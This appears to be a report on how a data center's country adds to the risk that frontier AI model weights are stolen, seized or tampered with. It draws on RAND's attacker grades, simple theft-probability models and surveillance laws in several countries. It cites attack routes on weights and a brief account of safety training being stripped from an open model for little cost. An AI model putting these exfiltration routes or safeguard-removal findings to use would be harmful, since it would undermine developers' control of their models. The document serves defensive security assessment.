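# Country-level security risk for storing frontier AI model weights

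## Model weights and what it means to keep them abroad

Country-level security risk is the part of the danger to an AI company's models that comes from where a data center is located. It depends on whose police can enter the building, whose spies work nearby, who staffs it, and whether a war might reach it. The company has to protect the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, because anyone who has them and enough chips can run the model. A developer (the company that trained the model and owns the weights) may sell a frontier model, one at or near the highest capability of its time, to customers on several continents. To serve them from nearby, it keeps full copies of the weights in several countries.

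A frontier model has billions of weights, which are numbers that training adjusts, as CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* explains. Weights are expensive to produce but need little storage space. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of frontier AI, describes them as essentially a single computer file. A model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a pocket-sized drive. Copying it over a connection of ten gigabits a second takes about 13 minutes.

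Every data center that serves a model needs its own copy of the weights. Serving, or inference, means running the finished model to answer users. The model writes its answer a fragment of a word at a time, and for each fragment the chips work through a large part of the weights. They can do this many times a second because the weights are in memory beside the processors. If a data center in Tokyo had to fetch them from Virginia over that ten-gigabit line, each fragment would take 13 minutes, or more than a minute if the model used only a tenth of its weights at each step. So the operator (the company that runs the data center, often not the developer) loads a full copy on site.

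A developer could instead send the customer's question to Virginia and the answer back to Tokyo, but running the model near the user reduces delay and bandwidth costs, according to the Brookings scoping paper *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026). Some customers must also keep their data inside a region. Keeping weights abroad is therefore mostly a commercial decision, and a developer can make it separately for each model.

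### Training, storage and serving

What a thief could steal from a site depends on the work done there. During training, the developer repeatedly saves the changing weights, and its researchers need to work with them. The same machines hold training data and proprietary software, so a thief could take the current model, which may be unreleased, and also learn how to build the next one. Brookings sees the most distinctive risk in facilities that develop frontier models, and it includes research inference in that development work, along with training. Training is also the easiest work to keep in the home country, because no user is waiting for a response.

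Weights are least exposed when they are only stored, because an encrypted file can stay on a disk for months with its key in another country, and few people have any reason to open it.

Model weights are harder to protect when they are being served than when they are only stored. Serving requires keeping them in usable form on machines that take requests from the internet, at many sites, in buildings where someone else may control physical access. However, a serving site doesn't need the training data or training code, so a thief who gets in would get the finished model but not the data and code needed to train its successor.

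### Theft, tampering, seizure and destruction

Stealing weights means exfiltrating them, or copying them out of the place where they are meant to stay. The original remains and the service keeps running, so the developer may never find out.

Tampering means changing the stored weights, or the software around them, so that the model behaves differently for the people who rely on it. It is harder to notice than to fix, because a developer that suspects it can compare the stored weights with a clean copy and reload the clean copy.

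If the host state (the government of the country where the data center is located) or an armed group seizes the machines, the seizure is at least visible, and the developer loses that site at once. Whether the new holder also gets the weights depends on whether it can read them. If the disks are encrypted and the keys are elsewhere, it may get only hardware, but if it takes the machines while they are running, it could get more. It also gets chips to run the model on, which someone who steals only a file has to find separately. A host state can also benefit from a data center without seizing it. Brookings warns that facilities that are expensive to move give the host leverage in a diplomatic dispute.

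When an attack destroys equipment in a data center, the operator loses that equipment and customers lose service, but the weights survive in other copies and no rival obtains them. Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centers in this kind of attack in March 2026.

A single grade for a country hides the difference between the risk to computing capacity and the risk to secrets. A country with honest courts and police that is within range of hostile missiles is a poor place for computing capacity, but perhaps a tolerable one for secrets. A peaceful country with an intrusive security service may be safer for computing capacity than for secrets.

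### Why theft cannot be undone

A developer can control a model only through servers that it runs or can reach. When Anthropic found people using its model Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, it banned and reported the accounts, and CBS News notes that this kind of oversight was possible because the system is closed. Banning accounts would not stop people who run their own copy of a model, including a stolen one. According to *Anthropic и OpenAI предложили разные способы остановки опасных ИИ* (2026), OpenAI told California's governor in a letter on 20 October 2026 that the developer of an openly published model cannot always switch off independent copies on outside infrastructure.

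The model's trained refusals would not last long either. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reviews experiments on removing them, including one in which Lermen and colleagues stripped the safety training from Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open model from Meta, for under $200 of computing. That model is old, and the cost for a current one may well be different, but it would have to be several orders of magnitude higher to matter to a thief who has avoided the cost of training.

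How much the thief gains is less settled. *Certified Safe* treats having the weights as functionally equivalent to having trained the model, which somewhat overstates the gain. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) quotes a more careful claim from RAND, an American research organization, that in some cases, though not all, the weights could let a malicious actor use the full model at a tiny fraction of its training cost. The thief still needs chips, serving software and engineers, and cannot learn from the weights alone how to train the next version. Those are real obstacles for a criminal gang, but a state with large data centers already has most of what it needs.

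### What falls outside the question

Some developers publish their weights, as the Chinese company Moonshot did with Kimi K3. Anyone with the hardware can download and run such a model, so storing its weights abroad doesn't put a secret at risk. Tampering with a served copy and losing the service still matter, but those are ordinary risks of cloud computing.

Distillation, which means training a model on the answers of someone else's model, is also out of scope, although news reports often conflate it with theft. In September 2026 the NSA, FBI and CISA warned that six firms based in China had distilled Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok on an industrial scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Distillers query the model and never get access to the weights, so moving the data center to a safer country would not stop them.

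### Where a closed model runs today

Anthropic's *Deploy Claude confidently, wherever you are*, for example, lists the regions where each cloud provider serves Claude. Amazon's Bedrock covers the United States, Canada, Europe and the Asia-Pacific region, and Google's Vertex covers the same regions except Canada. Microsoft's Foundry covers the United States, with Europe "coming soon", though elsewhere the page already includes Foundry among the ways to choose a particular European country. For the Asia-Pacific region, the page lists Japan, South Korea, Singapore, India and Australia.

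Anthropic guarantees customers of a regional endpoint that processing stays within the region they chose. Since a model cannot run without its weights, a full copy of them must also be in that region. Regional customers can use three recent models, Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5. That list omits Claude Fable 5, which CBS News mentions among advanced closed models. Anthropic may be holding some models back from regional data centers, or the list may be out of date, since it also omits Opus 5.5, the model in the code example of Anthropic's programming guide *Data residency*.

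The default setting for customers who use Claude through Anthropic's own interface is "global", which allows inference to run in any available geography. The guide does not name the countries. Keeping inference in the United States costs 1.1 times the standard rate on recent models. A separate setting controls where customer data is stored, and its only option is the United States. A customer's files can therefore be stored in the United States while the weights used to process them are in another country.

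Both settings concern customers' data, and neither shows where every copy of the weights is stored. A list of serving regions doesn't show this either. "Europe" may mean one country or several, and lists for customers need not include backups, research copies or copies held ready in case another site fails.

Developers may not fully control even the copies they know about. TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI* reports that Tom Duff Gordon, OpenAI's head of policy for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, told a British parliamentary committee that the company does not always control its models when someone else serves them. Anthropic's representative also said that the ability to switch a model off depends on who is serving it. An assessor would need the developer to say which copies exist at each site and who can access them.

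### The public record of thefts

RAND counted one or two leaks of leading models before mid-2024. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025. Both findings can be true, because someone with authorized access to the weights can leak them without breaking in to steal them.

In April 2026 Senators Grassley and Banks wrote to nine AI companies to ask whether they could prevent Chinese actors from stealing their models (Office of Senator Banks, 2026). The letters contained nine questions, with answers due by 20 May. One asked how many Chinese nationals had direct or indirect privileged access to weights, according to Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* (2026).

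Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, followed with letters to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI, which Reuters reported on 1 October. He asked for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to access their weights illegally, and for details of their defenses. Alper, in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, the French version of the Reuters story, adds that few thefts of weights by malicious actors are publicly known. The companies did not immediately respond to Reuters, and no reply to Khanna appears to have become public since.

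One later case does involve weights, though not a frontier developer's. Fireworks AI, a California company that helps businesses run open models, suffered two breaches in October 2026. In the second, criminals attacked a third-party cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research machines and reached the machines through it (Greig, 2026, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*). The intruders reached data that included unfinished model weights belonging to a few customers (杨, 2026, *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*). The company believes that the group wanted login credentials, to use or resell access to AI models (Gil, *Hackers Stole Thousands of Uber Drivers’ Data Through an AI Startup*), so the weights were probably not the main target. For anyone judging a site abroad, the intruders' route through a company that Fireworks had hired matters more than the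 data they reached.

The lack of any confirmed theft of a frontier model offers little reassurance. Suppose five developers each held frontier weights for three years and no theft became public. With no events in 15 developer-years, the usual rule (three divided by the years observed) gives a 95 percent upper limit of one publicly known theft per developer every five years. If only one theft in four becomes public, the upper limit on the true rate is four per developer every five years. Nobody knows what share of thefts becomes public, because capable intelligence services try to leave no trace and companies that find one have reasons to keep quiet.

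### The question Brookings posed

Assessors therefore cannot estimate a country's risk from past losses, and no public method for judging it is generally accepted. Brookings announced on 3 August 2026 that it would develop a framework over the following nine months, to about May 2027. Google.org, Google's charitable arm, supports the project, and Google has a commercial interest in where governments allow data centers.

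Brookings writes from the standpoint of American national security, so it also weighs concerns that a developer might leave to governments, such as the technological lead over China. It takes overseas hosting as given, since companies already serve users from abroad and the United States announced agreements in May 2025 for frontier data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Brookings set out to determine which assets and workloads can go in which jurisdictions, and under what conditions. In its planned framework, it would separate kinds of computing work and examine the host country's laws, security capabilities and alignment with the United States, who owns and controls the facility, and which weaknesses technology, contracts or diplomacy could fix.

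## What a location adds to the risk of theft

A site's country risk for theft is the chance of theft that its location adds to the risk from remote attacks, which can reach a site anywhere. A hacker can attack data centers in Norway and Ohio from the same place, so moving weights between them barely changes the risk from that hacker. A burglar, a bribed technician or a police officer has to reach the building or its staff, and how easily they can depends on the country.

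Every country adds some risk of theft, including the developer's home country. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* cites attackers who posed as night janitors to install keystroke recorders at the London office of Sumitomo Mitsui Bank, and intruders who broke into one Chicago data center four times in two years. An assessor therefore compares how much risk each country adds.

### RAND's grades of attacker and defense

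Most of the vocabulary for discussing weight theft comes from RAND (2024). It sorted attacks into five grades of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, according to the people, time, money and existing infrastructure behind a single operation. Each grade has a matching security level, SL1 to SL5, for a system meant to withstand it.

| Attacker grade | Who it typically covers | Resources for one operation | What the matching security level should achieve |
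|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1 likely stops them |
| OC2 | Professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2 likely stops most of them |
| OC3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with far less money but real access | SL3 likely stops them |
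| OC4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million, plus state resources | SL4 likely stops most of them |
| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion, plus access built up over decades | SL5 could plausibly stop most of them |

RAND's OC grades apply to individual operations, so one country can run operations of several grades. RAND estimated that the top cyber powers can each carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but it reserved OC5 for the few operations that matter most to them. An assessor therefore has to judge how much a state wants the weights at a site as well as how capable it is of stealing them.

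RAND assigned each defensive measure to the lowest level whose attacker could feasibly carry out the attack it defends against. Insiders fall into OC3, for example, so a site that meets only SL2 has no defenses designed against them. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it, and the number of independent layers of security rises from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5. In 2024 RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve, and some of its experts doubted that any system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Others thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker.

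### How RAND scored the attacks

RAND listed 38 attack vectors, which are distinct techniques that bring an attacker closer to the weights, and grouped them into nine categories. It included techniques for which it found a real case, techniques that most of the experts who commented thought were new but likely, and a few that several experts said states had used in secret.

The 32 experts RAND interviewed were 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies, six government specialists in information security, six people from the security industry, four independent AI experts and two specialists in insider threats. They first estimated how feasible each technique was for each grade of attacker. RAND then showed them provisional scores, asked for corrections and held workshops where they could argue in person. Most commented on less than half of the techniques.

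The final scores run from 1 to 5, and each covers a 20-point range in the percentage chance that a single operation succeeds. A 1 means up to 20 percent, and a 5 means more than 80 percent. RAND gave bribery a 4 at OC4, or 60 to 80 percent. It had the experts imagine an average technology company with SL1 security as the victim, and it counted an attack as successful if it brought the thief a useful step closer to the weights. The chance of stealing a frontier model with a bribe should be much lower if the developer is well defended, and a thief usually needs several such steps.

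The scores are rounded expert estimates, and some experts gave comments or ranges instead of numbers. RAND had no measurements of how often these attacks are tried, so the scores don't show that. Counting publicly known cases wouldn't have helped much with state attacks, because many of the national security experts said the vast majority of the well-resourced ones they knew of had never become public.

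The experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking and attackers up to OC3, but disagreed widely on physical access, supply chains, human intelligence, and what OC4 and OC5 attackers can do. The scores are therefore least reliable for states that rely on human intelligence and physical access, and those attacks account for most of the difference in risk between countries.

### Later work on the framework

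RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) extended the framework to the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better. It kept the five attacker grades and the nine categories, and used the help of 20 experts to identify 44 attack vectors, six of them new. It also set separate security levels for weights and insights, so a developer could aim for level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights.

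For sites abroad, it is useful to consider the theft of know-how separately from the theft of weights, because someone who overhears researchers can steal an insight without touching a computer. Even a site that only serves a finished model can lose some know-how, since the weights can reveal some of the methods used to develop it.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also found that experts' views on physical security differed by professional background. Some experts from conventional cybersecurity questioned whether the most expensive measures, such as shielded rooms, were necessary or worth the cost, while experts from the intelligence community mostly considered them essential against states. Two competent assessors from different backgrounds could therefore rate the same foreign site quite differently.

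Other groups have focused on reaching SL5. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out a first version of a standard, and more than 50 participants are helping to write a roadmap and a standard, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, the lead author of the 2024 report, proposed a national effort to reach SL5. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* finds that, outside classified settings, current data center standards rarely recommend enough protection against emanations, the signals that leak from working equipment.

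RAND's two reports grade attackers and defenses, and neither grades countries.

### Which attacks depend on the place

RAND's descriptions of the techniques are detailed enough to sort its nine categories by how much a site's location changes the attacker's chances.

| Category | Vectors | Effect of location | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized physical access | 7 | Strong | Someone has to reach the building, the machines or an employee's devices |
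| Human intelligence | 5 | Strong | Recruiters need to meet staff, and threats work best where staff and their families live |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | Moderate | Wiretaps and leaked signals often require equipment nearby or help from a local network |
| Supply chain attacks | 3 | Moderate | Software suppliers are global, but builders, maintenance firms and deliveries are local |
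| Running unauthorized code | 4 | Weak | Attackers can exploit software flaws from anywhere |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | Weak | Attackers can steal passwords and trick staff online |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Weak | Sites in different countries use the same software and encryption |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Weak | Staff make configuration mistakes and forget about copies in every country |
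| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Weak | Attackers go through the model or its software |

By this count, location makes little difference to 20 of the 38 techniques, some difference to six and a large difference to 12. The count doesn't measure how much of the risk falls in each group, because attackers use some techniques far more often than others.

In RAND's table, nine techniques score 1 for every attacker up to criminal gangs (OC3) but higher for at least one of the two state grades, though RAND counts eight in its text. Four are physical, such as getting past locks and cameras or sending an armed team. Two more are getting an agent hired and gaining a hold over the company through investments and business deals. A seventh, reading signals that leak from equipment, often requires someone to be close by. So a large part of what states can do and criminal gangs can't depends on having people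 or equipment near the target.

Foreign states don't always have to send their own people. RAND notes that if a building is easy to enter, a capable attacker can anonymously hire local criminals at almost no risk to itself. Ordinary burglary and bribery in a country are therefore some evidence of the danger from foreign intelligence services too. Encrypting the disks doesn't solve the problem, because an intruder who reaches the machines can leave something behind that captures keys or data later.

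The division between local and remote attacks isn't exact. A developer that opens a site abroad creates another copy of the weights, and RAND gave the theft of extra, less secure copies a 5 for both state grades. That risk comes from having another copy to protect, and would exist even if the new site were across the street. Remote attacks can also be easier if local staff are slow to install updates, although this is a weakness of the operator more than of the country.

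### The host state as an attacker

RAND mostly assumed that a state attacker would be foreign and work in secret. It warned that companies will find it significantly harder to protect model weights in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power for operations at home. The host state doesn't have to get people into the country, hide them from the police and get them out again, as a foreign service does.

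The host state controls the police, so its officers run little risk of arrest if they break into a data center, and the operator has nobody to call for help. Foreign agents who do the same may go to prison, and whoever sent them may be exposed.

The host state also issues permits, and an operator that needs its license renewed will hesitate to refuse a fire inspector or building official who asks to see rooms closed to other visitors. If the state controls the power grid and the telephone network, it can tap lines outside the site or cut the power. An outage can also make theft easier, because staff rushing to restore service may bypass their own safeguards. RAND describes attackers who would cause a disruption for that reason.

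Servers and engineers have to cross the border, where customs officers can delay or open a shipment and border officers can demand an engineer's laptop. RAND notes that states often gain access to people's devices at airports under the pretext of a security inspection. Device searches also happen in countries that aren't hostile. American border officers detained a NASA Jet Propulsion Laboratory employee returning from Chile and pressured him into letting them search his work phone. Many states can also use compelled access, the legal power to make a company hand over data or cooperate.

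These advantages don't fit on RAND's scale. Each grade includes all the abilities of the grades below it, so an OC3 attacker should never be able to do something that an OC5 attacker can't. But a government with mediocre hackers may rate no higher than OC3 abroad and still be able to send soldiers into a data center at home. RAND gave a military takeover only a 1 at OC4 and a 2 at OC5, and its scores take into account whether an attacker would accept the consequences, which for a foreign power include likely retaliation. On the day of the 2021 coup in Myanmar, the country's own military sent armed soldiers into data centers nationwide and held employees who resisted at gunpoint.

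An assessor should rate the threat from the host state separately for sites on its own soil, and should also rate the building's security level separately against that state. An SL4 building should withstand most standard operations by a foreign intelligence service, but it may offer much less protection when the attacker controls the road, the power supply and the police station.

A host government that is able to take the weights may not want to. If it has spent years attracting data centers, it would risk investment and alliances by stealing from one. Its security services may also protect the site by catching other countries' spies before they reach the staff. If the developer's home country is a close ally, a competent host service could well prevent more thefts than it commits, but that competence is a reason for concern if relations are poor.

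### Putting the risk into a formula

To compare sites, an assessor can express the remote and local dangers in the same unit, the yearly theft rate. Let r be the rate of successful remote theft and c the rate of successful theft that depends on the location. If both rates stay constant and thefts happen independently, the probability of at least one theft in T years is

P = 1 − exp(−(r + c)T)

The exponential term is the probability that no theft occurs in T years. It is the product of the probabilities of no theft in each short interval, each slightly below 1. The formula gives the probability of at least one theft because the first theft does most of the damage. Once a rival has a copy, a second theft by the same rival adds almost no further harm.

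The following numbers are invented. Suppose that r is 2 percent a year and that the weights stay at the site for three years. With no local risk, the probability of theft would be 5.8 percent. In a safe country where c is 0.5 percent, it is 7.2 percent, so the location adds 1.4 percentage points. In a riskier country where c is 5 percent, it is 18.9 percent, and the location adds 13.1 points.

The choice of country also matters less when the remote risk is higher. In the example, choosing the safer country lowers the probability of theft by 11.7 points. If the developer's network were so weak that r was 20 percent, the same choice would lower it by only 6.8 points, from 52.8 to 45.9 percent, because a remote thief would often have got the weights anyway. A developer with poor network security should probably fix that before it considers location. As its network defenses improve, location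 accounts for more of the remaining risk.

RAND's scores estimate the chance that one operation gets a step closer to the weights, while c is the expected number of completed thefts in a year, so the scores can't be used directly as c. To get from the scores to c, an assessor has to estimate how many attempts a site will face each year and what share of them will succeed from start to finish. One attempt every ten years with a 5 percent chance of success gives a c of 0.5 percent, and one attempt every two years with a 10 percent chance gives 5 percent. These figures are also invented, and no public data exist to replace them. Estimating attempts and success separately is still useful, because an assessor who thinks one country is ten times as risky as another can be asked whether the difference comes from the number of attempts or their success rate.

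### Several copies of the same weights

A developer with many sites loses the weights if a thief succeeds at any of them. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that eight sites each have a local rate of 0.5 percent a year and a ninth has a rate of 5 percent. The total is about 9 percent a year, and the ninth site accounts for 56 percent of it.

The average local rate across the nine sites is only 1 percent, but one site accounts for more than half of the local risk. Halving the rate at that site would remove 2.5 percentage points from the yearly total, while halving the rate at all eight others would remove 2 points. If r is 2 percent for the developer as a whole, closing the risky site would lower the three-year probability of theft from 28.1 to 16.5 percent.

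A small data center holds the same weights as a large one, so a site's size doesn't affect how much risk its location adds. A developer may therefore take on most of its location risk for a small part of its business. This makes small sites in risky countries the obvious ones to close, or to limit to an older model whose theft would matter less.

This example counts the remote rate once, on the assumption that a remote attacker enters through the developer's own network, which all nine sites share. If each site also has its own systems exposed to the internet, r rises with the number of sites too, even when all of them are in safe countries.

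### When the risks are not independent

The sums above treat every theft as a separate stroke of bad luck, and several things can make that wrong.

Sites often share an operator, a supplier or a set of administrators. RAND reports that a 2022 breach at Okta, which manages logins for other firms, gave one criminal group access to 366 companies. If the same accomplice could get a thief into all nine sites, adding the sites' local rates would count one theft nine times and overstate the total.

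An assessor who estimates the risks of remote hacking and local accomplices separately could miss thefts that need both, making the total risk estimate too low. According to a press report that RAND cites, the attackers in the Stuxnet operation against Iran's nuclear program set up front companies and attacked five suppliers before a mechanic brought the malicious software into the plant on a USB device. Neither the remote nor the local part of the operation would have been enough by itself.

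If the developer closes its riskiest site, a state that wants the weights may target the next easiest one instead, which would raise that site's local rate. The fall from 28.1 to 16.5 percent is therefore probably a best case.

The host state causes the largest departure from the formula, because a single government decides whether to target any of the sites in its territory. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a government is determined to get the weights and would succeed at a rate of 50 percent a year at each site, and a 90 percent chance that it would never try. The average rate is 5 percent, as in the earlier example, but the probability of a local theft within three years is 7.8 percent, compared with 13.9 percent if the rate were a steady 5 percent. A second site in the same country would add only 1.7 points, instead of the 12 points that the formula gives for independent sites,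 because a government that wants the weights needs only one of the two. Spreading copies within the country therefore adds little risk, and any sign that the government has decided to take the weights should count for far more than the average rate suggests.

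## The host state's legal power over a data center

A government can often use existing statutes, rather than force, to make companies give it what it wants from a data center. An assessor should check those statutes for four powers: ordering a company to disclose data, ordering it to give technical help in secret, seizing its equipment, and stopping it from removing or deleting data. Lawmakers mostly wrote these powers with customers' messages and records in mind, so it takes some work to tell whether they also cover model weights. Brookings warns that even close allies' laws may not fully match American interests.

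### What each power could do to weights

A disclosure order makes a company hand over data that it holds. Police usually want evidence about a customer, and weights contain little of that. An order covers weights only if the statute applies to anything the company holds, or if officials are investigating the model itself. The European Union's AI Act comes close to the second case, since it lets the European Commission request access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it. The effect of an order also depends on who receives it. An operator that holds only an encrypted file, with the key in another country, can comply in full without giving the state usable weights.

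An order for technical help requires a company to change its systems to let the state in, or to keep an existing means of access open. The state's own staff can then take the weights, so the company may never hand them over itself. This is probably the most dangerous of the four powers for a developer, because the state can serve the order on the operator alone, and the operator may have to hide it from the developer.

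Officers who seize machines under a warrant get usable weights only if they can read the data on them, as in an armed seizure. Colocation, where several companies rent space in one data center, adds the risk that police investigating one tenant will take or switch off equipment another tenant depends on.

A ban on removing or deleting data can stop a developer from erasing its model weights before a raid, though the ban alone doesn't give the state access to them. Erasing the weights is otherwise the developer's best response, because the copy abroad is replaceable and the developer loses only the service from that site. If a court has ordered the operator to preserve everything, erasing the copy may be a crime. Even in countries with good courts, operators can be left holding data they can't safely delete. After American prosecutors shut down the file-sharing service Megaupload in 2012,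 its hosting company kept more than 1,000 servers idle while it asked a court what it could do with them.

### China's intelligence law

The National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017) has the broadest wording. Article 7 requires every organization and citizen to support intelligence work and keep its secrets, and Article 14 lets the intelligence agencies demand that support. Article 16 lets officers with the required papers enter restricted places, question people, and examine or take files and objects. Article 17 lets them requisition communications equipment, premises and buildings, and install their own equipment, but they must return everything afterwards and pay for it.

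These articles are not limited to customer data, so as written they would let the state demand disclosure of model weights, require technical help, or seize the weights. The law does not expressly ban deleting data, but Article 28 punishes anyone who obstructs intelligence work with up to 15 days' detention, or with prosecution in serious cases. Deleting a file that officers had requested would presumably count as obstruction.

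The law requires agencies to respect human rights and forbids them to leak trade secrets, and anyone can file a complaint about abuse. But no article requires a judge to approve a demand beforehand. China amended the law in April 2018, and the English summary by Du and Yu (2020) describes the power to demand help in much the same terms.

A promise from one part of the Chinese state may not bind another. According to the Government of Canada's *China’s intelligence law and the country’s future intelligence competitions*, only the Central Military Commission directs military intelligence. If a civilian ministry agreed to leave a data center alone, military intelligence might not be bound by that agreement.

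### Britain's secret notices

Part 9 of Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets a minister, in practice the Home Secretary, give a communications company a technical capability notice. The notice requires the company to build or maintain the ability to help with later warrants, and it can cover things done outside the United Kingdom. The minister must first consult the company and must consider the notice necessary and proportionate. A Judicial Commissioner, a current or former senior judge, must then approve it. The commissioner checks whether the minister's decision was lawful and reasonable, which is an easier test to pass than if the commissioner made the decision afresh. A notice lasts two years unless the minister renews it.

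The Act defines a telecommunications operator broadly enough to cover most AI hosting. The definition includes anyone who offers people in the United Kingdom a service that helps them create, manage or store communications, and "communication" includes data of any description. Some obligations apply only to companies that serve more than 10,000 people, which might exempt a colocation firm with a few corporate tenants, but not the developer of a popular model.

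The British government needs a separate warrant to take data, because a technical capability notice doesn't authorize that. Under *The Investigatory Powers (Technical Capability) Regulations 2018* (2018), a notice can require a company to prepare to help with equipment interference warrants, the legal basis for state hacking. The Investigatory Powers Act allows such a warrant to seek communications, data about equipment or any other information, which is broad enough to include weights. The government would still have to show that it needed the weights for a purpose such as national security. British law therefore probably lets the government obtain weights by using a notice and then a warrant, though no court seems to have tested this.

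Two limits in the law help a developer. A notice can make a company remove only encryption that it applied or had applied on its behalf, so an operator can't be made to remove encryption that the developer added independently. The minister could serve a second notice on the developer, but British courts can enforce a notice against a company abroad only if the notice concerns interception or communications data (records of who contacted whom, and when), not equipment interference. A developer with a London office wouldn't have the second protection.

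Section 252 is vaguer and reads more like the Chinese law. It lets the minister order an operator in the United Kingdom to take any steps the minister considers necessary for national security, including providing facilities that help an intelligence service work more effectively. Steps that normally need a warrant still need one, and a Judicial Commissioner has to approve these notices too.

Neither the company nor its staff may reveal a notice's existence without the minister's permission. An operator in Manchester that receives one therefore can't warn the developer whose weights it holds.

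The Act also gives the government some power to block changes. A company that objects to a notice can send it back for review. During the review it doesn't have to comply, but it may not make changes that would reduce its ability to help with warrants. Withdrawing a model from Britain might well be such a change. The minister can also require companies that have helped with warrants before to disclose certain changes in advance.

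### Australia and the Gulf

Under Australia's Assistance and Access Act of 2018, agencies can order a company to give help it can already give, and the Attorney-General can order it to build a new capability. As passed, the Act doesn't require a judge to approve these orders, and anyone who reveals one can be imprisoned for up to five years. The Act covers anyone who provides an electronic service with users in Australia, which presumably includes AI model developers.

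Its main safeguard is a ban on orders that would create a systemic weakness in a product. This protects the product's other users when the police target one of them. The ban may not protect model weights, because an order to copy one file from one building need not weaken anything for anyone else.

Bahrain has legislated to limit the reach of its own law. ComplexDiscovery's *Digital embassies get a global rulebook in WEF and Bain white paper* (2026) describes a 2018 Bahraini decree that lets foreign states apply their own laws to designated cloud environments inside Bahrain, once Bahrain has approved each provider. At any site without that approval, Bahrain's ordinary police and security powers apply. The decree is a poor guide to those powers, so an assessor would need advice from a local lawyer.

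### The order to Apple

No government seems to have publicly used any of these powers to obtain model weights. The best-documented British technical capability notice concerned Apple customers' files, and it shows how little outsiders might learn if a government sought weights.

Britain gave Apple a first notice in January 2025. The case about it proceeded on assumed facts so that the court could discuss the notice without confirming it. Computer Weekly's *Home Office ‘backdoor’ seeks worldwide access to Apple iCloud users’ data* reports that, on those facts, Apple had to maintain the ability to disclose data stored by any iCloud user in the world. Police and intelligence services would then have used warrants against particular targets. In February, Apple stopped offering British customers the option of encrypting their files so that Apple itself couldn't read them.

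In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the American director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for access to iCloud data. This proved true only for Americans' data. Britain kept the power to make such demands, and in September it issued a second notice that covered only British users, according to Euronews' *Apple challenges the UK's second attempt to gain access to iCloud data* (2026).

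The British government kept refusing to confirm that any notice existed. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal (2026), the court that hears complaints about surveillance powers, ended that refusal on 19 November 2026, about 22 months after the first notice. Its judgment quotes a letter in which two members of the US Congress wrote that Britain had allowed Apple to brief the vice president, the attorney general and their staff but had forbidden it to discuss the details with Congress. A developer with a similar notice might need the British government's permission to warn the US government.

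Journalists learned of the notice to Apple, a very large company, from sources in government. A notice to a regional data center operator would probably attract less attention, so the absence of known cases involving model weights is weak evidence that none exist.

The legality of the notice is still undecided. Digitec's *iCloud backdoor* lists five of Apple's arguments, two of which would matter to an AI developer. Apple argues that the government may not order the interception of communications outside the United Kingdom, and that the Act doesn't let the government dictate which security features a company offers. If Apple loses on the second argument, a minister might be able to stop a developer from adopting encryption that would prevent the state from reading its data.

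### Why the written law misleads

Counting written surveillance powers can understate the risk in a country whose courts never rule against the government. If such a country had almost no surveillance legislation, it would look safer by that count than Britain, which can issue secret notices that apply abroad, bars recipients from disclosing them, and prohibits changes to systems during a review.

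Judging a state's power over a data center by its written law alone would almost certainly be a mistake. In a country where the law does not constrain the security service, its head can telephone the operator and ask for what he wants. The operator has no order to appeal to a judge, and there is no limit on what officers may take. Nobody could have predicted the army's raids on data centers in Myanmar by reading the telecommunications law.

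British ministers need a stated reason, a commissioner's approval and a case that might withstand a legal challenge. The courts sometimes refuse them. In an earlier ruling in the Apple case, the tribunal held that it had to accept the Home Secretary's view of national security unless that view was irrational or legally flawed, but it still ruled against her in November 2026. According to the Administrative Court Blog's *Hoisting the flag while briefing the press* (2026), she told the tribunal that an investigation had found no government source for the newspaper reports, but she gave no details of the investigation and no assessment of any harm from the earlier disclosures.

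However, this protection is slow. The tribunal expects to hear the main case in the first half of 2027, when the second notice will be 16 to 21 months into its two-year term. Until then the order stands, as TechRadar's *'A victory for privacy:' UK forced to confirm Apple’s encryption backdoor order* notes. A ruling this late can still protect customers' future messages, but it can't recover weights copied in the first month.

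Britain is the better place to store weights, mainly because its government is less likely to try to take them. If it did try, it would be harder to detect than a government that sends soldiers, because the operator would have to stay silent and Britain's intelligence services are skilled.

The Chinese law repeatedly requires agencies to act "in accordance with the law". It also bans leaking trade secrets, which on paper protects a developer, but in practice the protection depends on whether anyone would enforce the ban against an intelligence agency. Published rule-of-law scores give a rough first indication of this for any country. A case in which a company refused a demand from the security services, won, and kept its license would be better evidence.

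### Control through ownership

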